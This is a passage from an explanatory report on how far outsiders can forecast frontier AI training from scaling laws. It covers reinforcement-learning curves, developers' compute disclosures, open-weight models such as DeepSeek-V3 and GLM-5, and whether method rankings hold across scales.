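R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, four times C_mid brings 80% of that gain and nine times brings 90%. Pretraining loss also has a floor but approaches it far more slowly.

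Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours well. This extrapolation only doubled the compute, within a single run, and was tested on problems like those used in training. It shows that steady progress can continue predictably, but outsiders can't use it to work out how much a larger base model would gain. Some recipes that did better with little compute also levelled off at lower performance, so a short test could make the wrong recipe look better.

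Reinforcement learning may work much better on large models because it needs some successes to reinforce. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a problem has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is below 2%, so the model learns nothing from most problems. DeepSeek's 2025 results for its R1 reasoning model fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 base model on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, whereas a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 47.0% after similar training. The two base models also differed in data and architecture, so size may not explain the whole gap.

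Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Nobody has published a measure of its efficiency as clean as the one for pretraining, and its results depend on every earlier stage of training. It is also unclear how to measure better performance on tasks unlike those in training, which may be reinforcement learning's greatest benefit.

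### What developers have disclosed about the frontier

Kaplan also writes in the post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that public estimates have typically been too high, and that the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a similar statement by Sam McCandlish, who, like Kaplan, co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 paper. McCandlish said that some of the models under 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, and that many used far less than that amount.

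The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Willison (2025) had earlier reported in a note that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, a sign that outsiders were guessing too high.

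If this is right, the open experiments are closer to the frontier in compute than many people assumed. Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of the 2026 Claude models would have used less than 2.7 times as much. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use 300 times the compute of Delphi's largest run, and Marin's forecast for that run succeeded in extrapolating by about the same factor. Extending a curve to such a model is therefore a smaller statistical problem than extending it to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

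The same disclosure makes it harder to assume that frontier training resembles the open experiments. If methods have contributed more than compute, outsiders most need to know the methods, but companies keep many of them secret. Suppose a company's methods need a tenth of the compute of an open recipe to reach the same loss. Its run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reach a loss that the open recipe reaches only at 5 × 10²⁶. An outsider who applied the open recipe's scaling curve to the company's true compute would predict too high a loss, even if the curve had been fitted precisely.

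*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the published losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI may have used much more compute, found better methods, or both. Because the trend plots loss against release date, it can't by itself separate these explanations or show that a scaling law has failed. Outsiders also can't compare the level of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's, because each company tests on its own code.

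Progress in methods is also hard to separate from growth in compute. According to Forethought, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the levels of compute that developers were actually using, but only 155 times more efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain came from methods that work better in larger runs, so small open experiments would have missed most of it. Anthropic's claim that algorithms mattered most therefore doesn't imply that the company could have made the same progress without more compute.

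### Large open-weight models as a bridge

Outsiders can study some models that are much closer to the frontier than the open scaling suites. The table gives the published sizes of several, including GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026. The compute figures for all models except Llama 3 come from the 6ND rule, where N is the number of active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate pretraining compute (FLOP) |
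|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3 405B is close to the frontier in compute, but it is a dense model from 2024, and Meta tuned it mainly on selected answers and human preferences instead of with large-scale reinforcement learning. The Chinese models have more recent designs but used only about a tenth to a fifth as much pretraining compute. Outsiders therefore cannot use any of these models to study more recent methods at near-frontier compute.

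Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all describe their architectures in detail, but none released its full training text or the complete results of its small runs. DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3 but not the experiments that led to its design. Moonshot explains how it stopped attention scores from growing out of control. According to a forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, its Kimi K2 model then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. But outsiders can't see how many designs failed before this run.

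That comment also lists methods from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that a 2025 study of algorithmic progress did not test. The study measured the effects of six components, such as the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. The untested methods include very fine-grained experts, a compressed form of attention, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. Outsiders know that these methods work in large models but have few public measurements of how each one's benefit changes with scale.

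The weights still allow a useful comparison at the late stage that Steel recommends. When a company releases the base model, as it was before reinforcement learning, anyone can measure its loss on new text in bits per byte. An independent group could also train small models with DeepSeek-V3's published design, fit a curve to their losses, and measure how far DeepSeek-V3's own loss is from that curve. A large gap would suggest that the training text or an unpublished part of the recipe matters. If the gap were small, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because better text and a worse fit could cancel out.

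### Curves, constants and rankings

The shape of the loss curve seems to transfer well. A power law with a floor describes dense models and models with a fixed number of experts, and it also works for repeated text once researchers count effective tokens. Kaplan says developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so the method evidently still works inside a frontier company. Much less evidence supports the S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning, and different kinds of tasks may need different curves.

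Published scaling constants transfer poorly between training recipes. The number of experts changes both the exponents and the best ratio, and stronger weight decay changes the value of repeated text. Applying a published constant to a frontier model therefore means assuming that the developer's recipe is nearly the same as the study's.

Rankings matter most to researchers who use small runs to choose between methods. Forethought compares methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, an older kind of network, was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was better, but not by how much at larger scales. OpenAI's and DeepMind's rules for splitting compute between model size and training data were about equally good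 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at frontier scale DeepMind's has a gain of 10 or more over OpenAI's. Researchers comparing the two at 10²⁰ FLOP could easily have ranked them wrongly.

Gains from separate methods don't simply multiply either. In the study Forethought describes, the individual improvements to the transformer should have given a combined gain of 3.5, but the combined model gained only 1.3. Ranking changes one at a time is therefore a weak guide to the best complete recipe.

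Some methods even do harm in small runs but help in large ones, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Suppose a method's gain is 0.8 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, meaning it wastes compute, and grows by 12% with every tenfold increase in scale. It would break even at about 10²¹ FLOP and reach a gain of about 1.8 at 10²⁶. A group that tested it only at 10¹⁹ would reject it, but one that also tested it at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ would see the gain rise from about 0.71 to 0.90 and have good reason to try it in a larger run.
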